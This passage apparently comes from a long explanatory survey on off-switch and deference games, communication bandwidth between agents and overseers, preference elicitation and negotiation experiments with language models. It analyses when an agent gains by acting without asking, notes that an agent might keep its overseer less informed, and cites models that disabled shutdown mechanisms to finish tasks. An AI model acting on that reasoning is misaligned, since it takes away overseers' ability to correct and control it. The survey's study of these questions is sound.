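If the agent always waits, the overseer has to decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0, running the program is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so the overseer refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so the overseer approves. The expected payoff is 1.

The agent can do better by running legacy code without asking and waiting only when the code is modern. The expected payoff is then (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and Garber and colleagues show that, without messages, no other plan does as well. The agent avoids supervision even though it shares the overseer's goal and the overseer is perfectly rational. If the agent asked about legacy code, the overseer would approve the code only on version 2.0, where legacy code fails.

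### One bit in either direction

Now suppose the agent can first send one bit, meaning "legacy" or "modern". The overseer then knows everything and approves the program only when it fits the computer, so the expected payoff rises to (3 + 5)/4 = 2, the highest possible. The agent still doesn't know the version, so it has to wait every time, which means the wider channel makes it defer more in this example.

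If the overseer instead sends the bit, naming the version, the agent knows everything it needs to decide. It can run the program when the program fits and switch itself off otherwise, without ever waiting. The expected payoff is again 2. If each side can send a bit, both plans reach 2, so the payoffs alone no longer determine who makes the decision.

Garber and colleagues prove that a larger set of messages never lowers the best achievable payoff, because the parties can ignore any extra messages. They also prove that always deferring is one of the best plans if the agent has enough messages to report everything it sees, and that never deferring is one of the best plans if the overseer can report everything it sees. The original off-switch game resembles the first case, since the overseer already knows everything the agent could report.

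### How one more message can end deference

An agent that has read a large codebase cannot report everything it saw. When an agent can report only part of what it knows, an extra message can make it defer less to its overseer.

Suppose an agent does three kinds of job. Jobs A and B each make up 1% of cases and have high stakes, and the other 98% are routine. The overseer is in one of four equally likely situations, and the agent cannot see which one. The table shows what each job is worth in each situation, multiplied by how often the job occurs. For example, job A is worth +500 in situation 1 but makes up 1% of cases, so its entry is +5.

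| Overseer's situation | Job A | Job B | Routine job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | −10 | −1 |
| 2 | −10 | +5 | −1 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | +1.5 |
| 4 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

The example comes from Garber and colleagues, with one entry in their table changed from +1 to +1.5. With +1, two very different plans are equally good when the agent has two messages.

If the agent can only wait or not wait, an overseer who is asked about every job cannot tell the jobs apart. The overseer approves only in situation 4, because the entries in every other row add up to less than zero. Routine jobs contribute 10 to the total if the agent waits, and −1 − 1 + 1.5 + 10 = 9.5 if it does them without asking. The agent therefore waits every time, and the expected payoff is 30/4 = 7.5.

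With two messages, the agent can tell the overseer which of the rare jobs it faces. The overseer approves job A in situations 1 and 4 and job B in situations 2 and 4, so these jobs contribute 30 instead of 20. But this leaves no message for routine jobs. If the agent used A's message for them too, the overseer would also approve them in situation 1, and they would contribute only 9. Doing them without asking still contributes 9.5, so the agent now asks only about A and B.

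A third message lets the agent announce routine jobs separately. The overseer approves them in situations 3 and 4, and they contribute 11.5. The agent again waits every time.

| Messages the agent can choose from | Share of cases in which it defers | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 7.5 |
| 2 | 2% | 9.9 |
| 3 | 100% | 10.4 |

The rare jobs can be made arbitrarily rare, so adding a single message can take an agent from always deferring to almost never deferring. Garber and colleagues state that this can happen with a message set of any size, but they leave open how often it happens in practice.

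Waiting is a signal to an overseer who knows the agent's strategy. In the file example without messages, the overseer can infer from being asked that the code is modern. New messages give the agent and overseer more joint plans to choose from, and under the best of these the agent may wait in fewer cases.

Giving the overseer more information can also make the agent defer less. In a variant of the file example, the overseer first sees only whether the version begins with 1 or 2, and the agent always asks. Once the overseer can tell version 1.0 from 1.1, the agent runs one of the two types of code without asking. With the new information, the overseer makes better decisions about the other type but worse ones about the type the agent now runs without asking. The expected payoff still rises, from 1 to 4/3.

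Messages from the overseer can also make an agent wait more. In another example by Garber and colleagues, an agent without messages waits in 20% of cases and switches itself off in the rest. With one bit from the overseer, it waits in 40% of cases but also acts alone in 20%, which it never did without messages. So how often an agent waits is a poor measure of safety unless one also knows what it does the rest of the time.

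### When asking has a cost

Asking carries no penalty in any of these examples. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies what happens when it does. In the paper's model, the overseer first sends the agent a list of the overseer's own choices between options, and the agent uses it to estimate what the overseer wants. The agent then proposes an action and either carries it out, drops it or defers to the overseer.

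The communication penalty is proportional to the length of the overseer's message, and deferring adds one more unit because it requires a further exchange. The agent chooses after the overseer has sent the message, so only the extra unit, and not the message's length, can directly affect its choice.

If the agent is certain what the overseer wants and the overseer makes no mistakes, asking leads to the same decision as acting alone. The two are equally good when messages are free, but any penalty for sending them makes acting alone better, so the agent always avoids supervision.

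An uncertain agent will ask its overseer before acting when the expected benefit of asking is larger than the charge. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that a command is worth +10 and thinks it is worth −10 otherwise. Asking avoids a loss of 10 in one case out of ten, so it is worth 1. At 99% certainty, asking is worth only 0.1. With a charge of 0.5, the agent would ask in the first case but not in the second. A wider channel lets the overseer send a longer list of preferences, which usually makes the agent more certain, so it can reduce deference even if there is no charge for the list.

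The agent's certainty may also be unjustified. Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which the agent learned from 30 choices by an overseer who sometimes made mistakes. An agent that kept only its best estimate of the overseer's preferences never deferred, even though asking carried no penalty.

Benavoli and colleagues advise overseers who value their supervisory role not to penalise messages. But questions take up an overseer's attention even when the agent isn't penalised for asking them, and an unlimited number could lead to the approval fatigue that Anthropic's engineers describe.

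### An overseer who misses the signal

An agent can use a question as a warning only if the overseer understands it as one. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot about to take an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that the shelf's bracket is giving way. Taking the item would be worth −840 on average to an operator who cares about accidents, compared with +430 if the shelf were sound.

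The operator cannot see the bracket and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. The action then seems worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, so an operator who treats the robot's question as routine would approve. Asking would reduce the payoff by 100 and change nothing, so the robot goes ahead without asking. An operator who put the chance of a hazard above 34% would have stopped it.

If the robot and the operator both know that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the question alone makes this operator stop it. The operator's initial estimate of the hazard no longer matters. If the robot doesn't know whether the operator cares about accidents, asking is still worthwhile when the chance that the operator does is above 100/840, or about 12%. The robot sends the same single bit in both cases, so the improvement comes from how the operator interprets it.

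If an agent asks about everything, its requests are no warning of danger. Tong suggests keeping requests rare so that they remain informative. Claude Code's users approve the vast majority of its requests, which suggests that those requests are a weak sign of danger.

Repeated interaction can correct the misunderstanding. The operator may learn from accidents, since 90% of attempts with the broken bracket end in a dropped item or a toppled stack, and no attempts with a sound bracket do. The robot can avoid some of these accidents by asking even when it expects the operator to ignore the question, if doing so makes the operator take the next question more seriously. Tong shows that asking in this way can be better than never asking, but does not work out the best combination of asking and learning from accidents.

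Garber and colleagues also give an example in which telling an overseer more about the situation lowers the expected payoff from 1/2 to 1/3, if the overseer ignores what the agent's question reveals. The better-informed overseer refuses an action that is bad on average, even though the agent could have asked only when it was good. An agent might therefore have a reason to keep such an overseer less informed, even though they have the same goal.

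### Do the assumptions hold for real agents?

The shared-payoff assumption is the hardest to satisfy. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result requires an agent that already tries to maximise the overseer's utility, and that building one is a difficult open problem. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments in which Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. If the agent's aims differ from the overseer's, the overseer may have no reason to believe the additional messages, as in other cases of cheap talk.

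The payoff may also leave out something the overseer cares about, such as keeping control. Garber and colleagues therefore warn that a plan with the highest payoff is not always desirable.

The agent also has to know the payoffs. Suppose it believes that running legacy code on version 2.0 has a payoff of −1, when the true payoff is −4. If the agent and overseer can't exchange messages, the agent would still run legacy code without asking, for an expected payoff of 1. Switching itself off whenever the code was legacy would yield 1.25. If it could report the type of code in one bit and then wait for the overseer to decide, the expected payoff would be 2 despite its mistake, because the overseer knows the true payoffs. This is a reason to widen the agent's channel to the overseer before the overseer's channel to the agent.

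Even with the right payoffs, the agent and its overseer may not find the best joint plan. Garber and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists further conditions that weaken deference, including an irrational overseer and an overconfident agent. An agent that can learn about the overseer's wishes from another source may also prefer to disable its off switch and learn more before deciding.

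Designers can build deference into the agent's goals instead of relying on these incentives. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) describes a small set of goals that guarantee an agent accepts correction in a version of Garber and colleagues' game, and extends this guarantee to several steps. Benavoli and colleagues propose giving a shutdown instruction strict priority over every other task.

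Requiring an agent to always wait can lower the payoff, but the loss may be small. In the file example, the loss is 3/4 without messages and zero once the agent can send one bit. In the example with three kinds of job, an agent with two messages would lose only 0.125 out of 9.875 by always waiting. Extra messages from the agent never lower the payoff under this rule, since the overseer can ignore them. Widening the channel is therefore safer when the agent has to defer than when it can choose whether to.

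### A test with language models

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) tested a repeated version of the choice with two language models of about 30 billion parameters, one of which played the overseer. The tasks involved tools such as email and payment services, and some instructions left out important details. For example, a user asked the agent to give guests access to a smart lock without saying for how long.

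At each step, the agent chose whether to act or ask, and the overseer chose at the same time whether to trust it or step in. Both models received the same reward, which fell if they caused harm or intervened unnecessarily. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, averaged over ten runs. The overseer was willing to step in at 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones.

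So the models learned when to defer without discussing it. But the experiment had no human overseer, neither model had private information, and the agent could signal only by asking or not asking. No known experiment with language models varies the number of messages and measures how often the agent defers, so the drop from 100% to 2% is so far only theoretical.

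## Can language-model agents manage with fewer bits than the worst case demands?

The exponential lower bounds on communication apply when a party may have any valuation in a very large class. Most preferences agents encounter in practice are less varied. An agent can manage with fewer bits if it knows which preferences are likely, or if a few rules describe the preference it has to convey.

### What prior knowledge saves

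Suppose a purchasing agent has a new client with one of 1,024 possible sets of preferences, or types. If all types are equally likely, identifying the right one takes 10 bits. If instead four common types share 90% of the probability equally, and the other 1,020 share the rest equally, the entropy is 0.9 × log2(1/0.225) + 0.1 × log2(1,020/0.1), or about 3.3 bits.

The best code gives three of the common types 2 bits each, the fourth 3 bits and almost every rare type 13 bits, which also averages about 3.3. A client with unusual preferences must therefore send 3 more bits than if the agent had no prior knowledge. The designer can limit this extra length by using the first bit to indicate whether the type is common. Common types then take 3 bits and rare ones 11, for an average of 3.8.

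Unusual clients do worse still if the agent may ask only two yes-or-no questions. Its best policy is to assume the client is one of the four common types, which is right for 90% of clients and wrong for the rest, whatever they answer. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that today's chatbots similarly serve users with majority preferences well and others badly, and that average satisfaction scores hide the difference.

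### When the prior is wrong

An agent may also be wrong about which types are common. Suppose in one industry only 10% of clients belong to the four types the agent expects. An ideal code for the probabilities the agent expects would take 12.2 bits on average for these clients, more than the 10 bits needed without a prior. A code built for their actual probabilities would take 9.7 bits. The difference of 2.5 bits is the relative entropy, the sum of P log2(P/Q) over all types, where P is a type's actual probability and Q is the one the agent expects.

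*Communication with Imperfectly Shared Randomness* (2014) points out that if both sides use the same wrong prior, messages become longer but remain clear. If their priors differ, the reader may decode a short message incorrectly. *The Price of Uncertain Priors in Source Coding* (Braverman and Juba, 2018) studies how many extra bits prevent this. If the two sides' probabilities for any message differ by a factor of at most α, a known scheme needs at most 2 log2 α + 2 bits more than the entropy. Braverman and Juba proved that for large α no error-free scheme can do much better. At α = 16 the scheme may need 10 extra bits, which is more than the prior saved in the 1,024-type example. If the reader can signal when it has understood, the number of extra bits falls to about the relative entropy, which is at most 4 bits here.

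Agents built on different language models may well have different priors. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models how likely various travellers were to choose each of 300 US airports as their destination. Llama models of different sizes named the same five most likely destinations in fewer than 13% of cases. Each model's own top five soon stabilised when the question was repeated, but its unlikely destinations kept changing. The smallest Llama model listed 29 destinations in one answer and 100 different ones over 20 answers. The study suggests that a model's prior is least reliable for unusual people, though it tested only whether the models were consistent, not whether they were right about real travellers.

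### Asking a few questions

An agent can use a prior to choose its questions as well as to shorten the answers. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, built a system that uses complete preference profiles to learn which preferences tend to go together, such as detailed explanations and worked examples. It asks a new user five questions, choosing each for what it reveals about the whole profile, then predicts the remaining preferences.

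Simulated users each cared about two to four features of an answer, such as its tone or level of detail. Bose and colleagues scored the answers on a scale from 0, for no information about the user, to 100, for the user's full profile. The system asked five questions and scored 80.8 on average. Using the population's average preferences without asking anything scored 75.5, and a language model trained by trial and error to ask questions scored 68.5. Most of the improvement therefore came from the average preferences, and the five questions added about 5 points. Choosing questions adaptively saved about one question compared with asking at random.

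Information about a user can also lead a system to offer too little. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models left out useful options when they had a user's profile or stored memories, and that the omissions differed between groups of users.

### Language-model proxies in auctions

*Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can reduce the number of questions in an auction of several items. Each bidder has a proxy, a program that questions the bidder and bids on their behalf. A bid lists bundles of items with their values, and any unlisted bundle is valued the same as the best listed bundle it contains. The auctioneer uses the bids to calculate the best division of the items and the prices. Proxies whose bidders are dissatisfied then ask more questions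 and revise their bids, until every bidder is satisfied.

The baseline was a classical learning algorithm that shows the bidder a bundle with prices and asks whether the bidder would prefer a different one. If so, it asks what the preferred bundle is worth, then tests removing each item in turn and drops those that add no value. For example, a bidder who names a printer, toner and a lamp may need only the printer and toner, so the algorithm adds that pair to its list of bundles. It eventually learns the exact valuation, but each new bundle can take one question per item.

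The table shows how many interactions with its bidder each proxy needed before the auction reached 75% of the best possible welfare.

| Proxy | Interactions |
|---|---|
| Classical algorithm | 10 |
| Language model that chooses between the same kinds of question | about 10 |
| Language model that also estimates the value of every other bundle | 4 |
| The same, after one open question in ordinary language | 2 |

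The fivefold saving came from the model's guesses at the value of bundles nobody had mentioned, and from the open question that informed those guesses. The proxies cut each guess by a quarter to avoid bidding more than a bundle was worth.

Guesses alone do not produce an exact valuation, so Huang, Lock and colleagues also built a hybrid. It starts with the open question and the model's guesses, and switches to the classical algorithm after ten rounds. It then multiplies the guesses by 0.95 each round, so they shrink as exact answers replace them. The hybrid approximated valuations sooner than the classical algorithm, but took about ten steps longer to learn them exactly.

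In these results, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played all 27 bidders as well as their proxies. It first wrote a description of each bidder, with a reason for buying, dollar values for some bundles and a rule for valuing the rest. Groups of three bidders then competed for six items, such as jams, scooters or Apple devices. Because one model played both sides, bidder and proxy shared a prior, which probably made the bidders' answers easier to interpret than a person's would be. The bidders also always answered honestly.

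The proxies reduce the number of times a person has to stop and think about a question, but not necessarily the number of bits communicated. A dollar value takes about 7 bits, while a free-text answer of 100 tokens carries about 370 bits at the density of ordinary prose. With six items, a bidder could state the value of all 63 bundles in 441 bits, so these auctions are too small to test the exponential bounds.

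Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues used a similar method for university courses in *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025). A student writes one description of their preferences, and a language model uses it to compare possible schedules on the student's behalf. In simulations, this raised the value of students' schedules by 19.3% over using only the usual form, which students often fill in with errors. Having students make 20 comparisons themselves raised it by 14.2%. The model's comparisons were right more than 71% of the time, and the training method tolerates errors as long as most answers are right. The simulations gave every course unlimited places, so they tested how well the system learned preferences, not how well it divided scarce places.

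Priors also save rounds in auctions without language models. *Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Paul Tosta, Arnold and Brero, 2026) cites an earlier auction design that starts with beliefs about bidders' values and updates them after each response. On average, it took 4.5 rounds to find prices that supported the best division of the items, compared with 21.3 for a method that adjusts prices step by step, even with the best step size for each auction picked in hindsight. Each bidder in these tests wanted only one bundle.

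### Stating preferences or showing them

Free text works only if people can describe what they want. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared people's written instructions with their past choices as information for an AI agent. In the experiment, 267 people each made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose for them. Claude Opus 4.5 received either the choices or the instructions and predicted what the same person would choose in 13 new pairs. Participants' bonuses could depend on these predictions, so they had a reason to write useful instructions.

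Claude predicted 65% of the new choices correctly with no information about the person, 71% from the instructions and 74% from the past choices. Two past choices worked as well as the instructions, unless they came from the easiest questions. Two choices carry at most 2 bits, while the instructions averaged 239 characters, or roughly 200 bits.

Text can convey these preferences, but people found it hard to write instructions that did so. When Claude wrote the instructions instead, based on a person's 13 choices, accuracy rose to 73%. Claude's instructions were more than six times as long as people's and referred to expected value much more often.

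The gap was largest for people whose choices did not fit standard economic theory. For example, someone may prefer a sure $10 to an 80% chance of $15, but prefer a 20% chance of $15 to a 25% chance of $10. Expected utility theory rules this out, because the second pair is the first with both chances divided by four. Each pattern of this kind lowered accuracy by 4.1 percentage points when Claude had the instructions and by 2.6 when it had the choices. For people who showed none of these patterns, the two sources worked about equally well.

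An overseer should not simply replace instructions with past choices, because although past choices worked better for 46% of people, instructions worked better for 28%. People were also poor at judging which worked better for them. Among those for whom it made a difference, 56% delegated their decisions to the more accurate agent, which is not significantly better than chance. When an agent had both sources and they implied different choices, the model it ran on affected which one it followed. Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time.

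### When to stop asking

Each question takes up some of the user's attention, so an agent needs a rule for when to stop. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have the agent ask only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost. Let V(b) be the expected value of the agent's best action given its beliefs b. If a question has possible answers y with probabilities p(y), and b_y are the agent's beliefs after hearing y, the question is worth

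Σ p(y) V(b_y) − V(b).

The agent picks the question with the highest worth and asks it if that exceeds the cost c. Otherwise it acts.

Suppose the agent is 70% sure that the firm wants a quiet printer rather than a fast one. If the right printer is worth 10 and the wrong one 0, acting at once yields 7 on average and asking first yields 10, so the question is worth 3. If the agent is equally unsure about which paper to buy, but only 1 is at stake, the question is worth 0.3. If each question lowers the payoff by 1, the agent asks about the printer and guesses which paper to buy. An agent that asks whenever its confidence is below a fixed threshold would treat both cases alike.

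Dong and colleagues tested the rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the alternatives to each task. In a game that mixed animals with higher-stakes diagnoses, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.01 with the rule at a penalty of 0.05 per question, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. But at a penalty of 0.20 it scored −0.96, which is worse than the 0 it would have scored by asking nothing. An agent with accurate beliefs would not lose on average by following the rule, so the model probably overestimated how much the answers would help.

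The rule also looks only one question ahead, which can be a mistake when an answer is useful mainly for choosing the next question. Paul Tosta and colleagues show this for a related rule in auctions. Suppose two bidders value an item at 2 and 1, at 4 and 3, or at 6 and 5, with probabilities of 25%, 35% and 40%. The auctioneer has to find a price that only one of them will pay. A price of 5 is the most likely to work on the first try, but neither bidder will pay it in either of the other two cases, so if it fails the auctioneer has to try 3 and perhaps 1. This takes an average of 1.85 rounds.

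A price of 3.5 works immediately only 35% of the time. But if it fails, either both bidders want the item or neither does, so the auctioneer knows what price to try next. The average falls to 1.65 rounds. In a larger example with 1,000 possible pairs of values, always trying the price most likely to work takes 334 rounds on average, while a better policy takes at most 10.

### Sending the preference as a program

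A preference over a billion bundles can have a short description. For example, a firm choosing among 30 items might value each printer at $200 with toner and at nothing without it, and need at most three printers. If the firm's agent sends this rule as a 1,000-bit program, the supplier's agent can run it on any bundle. Programs of up to 1,000 bits can describe fewer than 2^1001 valuations, while the proof of the exponential bound for 30 items uses 2^155,117,520. The bound therefore doesn't apply to agents whose preferences are known to fit into such programs.

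Some human preferences do seem to be this simple. In the lottery experiment, Ellis and Huang also fitted a standard formula for risk attitudes to each person's 13 choices. It predicted 75% of the new choices, about as many as Claude did.

In a negotiation between two parties, only one needs a valuation that a short program can describe. That party sends the program, and the other calculates the best division and replies with 30 bits, however irregular its own valuation is.

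Larger groups can still face a hard problem. Qiu and colleagues call a class of valuations succinct if polynomially many bits are enough to describe each valuation in it. If all bidders are succinct, they can send their full valuations, and anyone can then calculate the best division. The December 2025 theorems concern auctions that mix succinct bidders with subadditive or XOS bidders, whose valuations may be too long to send.

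In the earlier grid example, the XOS bidders want items from their own rows and the succinct bidders want whole columns. Without the succinct bidders, each XOS bidder could take its whole row without conflict. Suppose satisfying all the XOS bidders is worth 1 in total, satisfying all the succinct bidders is also worth 1 in total, and each column group on an XOS bidder's list contains 1% of the columns.

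If one group is on every XOS bidder's list, choosing that group leaves 99% of the columns intact and gives a welfare of 1.99. If the XOS bidders cannot find it and choose different groups, they break up many more columns. Qiu and colleagues calculate that short messages can then guarantee a welfare of only about 1.03. The succinct bidders' own messages are short, but these bidders make the problem hard by forcing the others to coordinate.

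When some bidders are succinct and the rest are subadditive, a simple protocol achieves the limit of a third of the best welfare. The parties work out one division that serves only the succinct bidders and another that serves only the subadditive ones, then choose the better. The first can achieve the succinct bidders' full share of the best welfare, but with short messages, the second is guaranteed to achieve only half of the subadditive bidders' share. In the worst case, the succinct bidders' share is a third of the best welfare and the subadditive bidders' share is two thirds, so either division yields a third.

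These limits matter mainly in very large auctions. The proof needs about a million XOS bidders for groups as small as 1% of the columns. With two XOS bidders, the theorem lowers the best guarantee from 75% by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A few simple bidders are easy to handle. For example, if ten bidders each want one bundle, the parties can try all 1,024 combinations of winners.

### Computing time, privacy and bargaining position

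Even when a program is short, finding the best bundle can take a long time. Two parties can divide 30 items in about a billion ways, which a computer can check if the programs run quickly. For 100 items there are about 10^30 ways, so the agents need a shortcut that fits the form of the preferences. They can handle far fewer items if a language model has to judge each bundle separately. The proxies of Huang, Lock and colleagues did this for at most 63 bundles, the ones their bidders had not valued. With 20 items there would be more than a million bundles.

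Training a neural network can move some of the computation to before the auction. Not counting training time, Paul Tosta and colleagues' network chose prices 300 to 900 times faster than the auction that updates its probability estimates each round. But the slower method needed fewer rounds in three of the four kinds of auction they tested.

A complete description also reveals information a party may want to keep private. Dong and colleagues note that even useful questions can involve sensitive information, such as medical symptoms, and that users should be free not to answer. In financial markets, the information a trader reveals about a planned trade has market value, so *Portfolio Preference Elicitation in Institutional Crossing Markets* (2026) treats answering as more than a communication burden.

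In a negotiation, full disclosure can also give away the gains from a deal. Suppose the firm would pay up to $100 for the spare pump and the supplier would accept $60. If the firm's agent sends a program that reveals the $100, the supplier can demand $99 and keep $39 of the $40 that the trade creates. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) therefore has each agent keep its limit hidden from the other while they exchange offers and messages.

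Short remarks can also reveal a negotiator's preferences. In *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026), a language model turns statements such as "delivery time is important" into probabilities about what the other side wants, and combines them with the offers that side has made. The method assumes such statements are broadly truthful, so an agent could try to mislead it with false ones.

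Both agents could instead send their programs to a neutral mediator that returns only the deal. Neither side would see the other's limit, and the messages could stay short. But an agent could send the mediator a false program to get a better price, so the mediator would need payment rules that make honesty worthwhile.

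## What do experiments with negotiating language models show?

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents trade belongings on their behalf. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The agents posted listings and haggled in ordinary language on the company's Slack, with no fixed protocol and no chance to consult the people they represented. They closed 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items, and the employees later exchanged the goods.

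The interviews lasted less than ten minutes, so the agents had little information about their owners. One agent bought a snowboard identical to one its owner already had.

Anthropic also ran three unannounced copies of the market to compare models. In two of the four runs, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, compared with a median price of $12. Both models used the same channel, so the difference came from the agents' skill. The people they represented barely noticed this difference and rated deals by the two models as equally fair. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices.

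A higher price only moves money from buyer to seller, so we can learn little about welfare from these figures. To measure how close the market came to the best possible outcome, we would need to know what each of 500 items was worth to each of 69 people. That is about 34,500 values, even if no item affects the value of another.

### One bit about the other side

In a laboratory market, the experimenters choose the valuations, so they can calculate the best outcome. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in three kinds of market. In the main experiments, copies of the same model played all the parties. The experimenters told each agent to maximise its own gain and gave it one of three levels of information about the others: none, a coarse summary, or their exact values.

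In the first market, agents A and B trade two resources, X and Y. A starts with two to six units of X and one of Y, and B starts with the reverse. Each prefers the resource the other has more of. They can exchange up to eight messages in total. From the coarse summary, each agent learns which resource the other prefers, which is one bit. The exact values are two numbers between 0 and 100, or about 14 bits.

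One bit is enough to find the best trade here, which is always to swap A's whole stock of X for an equal amount of Y. Suppose A has three units of X and values X at 45 and Y at 55, while B has three units of Y and values X at 95 and Y at 5. An agent that knows which good the other side prefers can tell that swapping all three units benefits both sides. From the exact values, it could also work out how much worse a deal the other side would accept.

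| Trade | A's gain | B's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gives 3 X for 3 Y | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| A gives 1 X for 3 Y | 120 | 80 | 200 |

If B proposes the first trade, A can counter with the second. Erdogan and colleagues call such a counteroffer extractive because it raises the gain of the agent making it but lowers the total gain compared with the previous offer. Making this counteroffer would be risky for an agent that knew only B's ranking. If B valued X at 55 and Y at 45, the second trade would leave B worse off by 80.

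The table shows the share of the maximum total gain that four of the models achieved, averaged over 90 markets.

| Model | With the ranking | With exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

GPT-6 Sol had little room to benefit from more detail, and it used the detail to demand more. In markets where B had the greater opportunity to extract value, GPT-6 Sol's counteroffers demanding more rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. B's gain grew by 11.1% of the maximum total, while A's shrank by 22.5%. Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 also did worse with exact values.

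Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna often missed the best trade when they had only the ranking, and they made better trades when they had the exact values. With the exact values, GPT-6 Luna also made more extractive counteroffers, but its better trades outweighed them. In principle, one bit is enough for any agent in these markets. Which models need more in practice could change with the next release or with different settings, since all the main runs used low reasoning effort.

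Exact values are more useful when there are more resources to trade. With ten resources, nine of the ten models achieved more with exact values than with rankings, and GPT-5.1's share of the maximum rose from 63.8% to 80.4%. The exact values take about 70 bits, compared with 22 for a ranking. A simple rule, in which each side hands over everything it has in plenty, now yields only 43% to 72% of the maximum because some of those transfers lower the total. These results come from only six different markets, each run a second time with two resource names exchanged.

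Exact values did less harm when a mediator used them. In a test with four models, a third copy of the model acted as mediator, with instructions to maximise the total gain. It proposed one trade, which the two agents could each accept or reject. With exact values, it came close to the maximum in the markets where those values had hurt direct negotiation. With less information, direct negotiation did better than mediation, because the agents could learn from each other's offers and the mediator could not. The experimenters gave the mediator the true values, so the test does not show whether self-interested agents would have reported them honestly.

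### Deals that fail on price

In the second market, an auction, three buyers and three sellers each want to trade one unit. Each names a single price without seeing the others' prices. The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair trades at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. If all the agents named honest prices, every worthwhile trade would happen, so the auction needs only one number from each agent.

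The coarse summary here ranks the buyers by value and the sellers by cost, which takes about 5 bits. When agents learned the exact values and costs instead, Claude Opus 5.5's share of the maximum gain fell from 94.6% to 64.1%, and Grok 4.7's from 97.4% to 62.1%. Nine of the ten models did worse with the exact figures. Erdogan and colleagues also tried six combinations of different models, and all six did worse, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points.

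The agents' prices still matched the right buyers with the right sellers. If every profitable pair had traded, they would have achieved more than 99% of the maximum. Suppose a buyer values the item at 80 and the seller's cost is 30. If both know these figures, the buyer may bid 40 and the seller may ask for 70. Because the bid is below the asking price, they lose a trade worth 50.

Better reasoning would not necessarily prevent this. If both named 55, neither could gain by changing its own price, but the same is true of every price from 30 to 80. The buyer prefers a low price and the seller a high one, and they cannot discuss which to choose. An agent that doesn't know the other's limit has more reason to name a price close to its own limit, because naming a more favorable price might lose it the trade. A single message proposing a common price could help, but this auction's rules did not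 allow messages.

The third market has one seller, one buyer and one item. The seller's cost and the buyer's value each lie between 20 and 100, and the coarse summary is that a profitable price exists. If the cost and value were drawn at random, such a price would exist half the time, so this summary also carries one bit. The agents can send two, four or six messages in total, and the last message can only be an acceptance or a rejection.

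With two messages, the first agent makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. GPT-5.1 sellers making that offer kept 68.8% of the gain in completed deals when given the coarse summary, and 97.3% when given the buyer's exact value. Exact information made deals more common but less equal. With four messages, GPT-5.1's rate of agreement rose from 70% to 93.3%, while the average completed deal fell from 0.84 to 0.24 on a scale where 0 means one side takes everything and 1 means an equal split.

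Longer conversations made the splits more equal for several models. With exact information, completed deals between GPT-6 Sol agents scored 0.06 for equality when the limit was two messages and 0.83 when it was six. Claude Opus 5.5's score rose from 0.24 to 0.92. Game theory doesn't predict this rise. With a limit of two, four or six messages, the agent that speaks first also makes the last offer, so it could take nearly everything if both sides were purely selfish and fully rational. The more equal splits therefore reflect how these models bargain. Grok 4.7 came closer to the theory. Even with six messages, its sellers kept 98.7% of the gain when they spoke first and 17.4% when they spoke second.

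### Raising or tightening the limit

Erdogan and colleagues also varied the message limit in the two-resource trade, from two messages to twelve. The higher limit raised GPT-5.1's share of the maximum gain by 30.6 percentage points when the agents started with no information about each other's values, but by only 2.8 points when they started with exact values. All but two of the ten models, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, gained more from the extra messages when they started with no information. This fits the theory of rounds, in which replies supply information that a single message could not.

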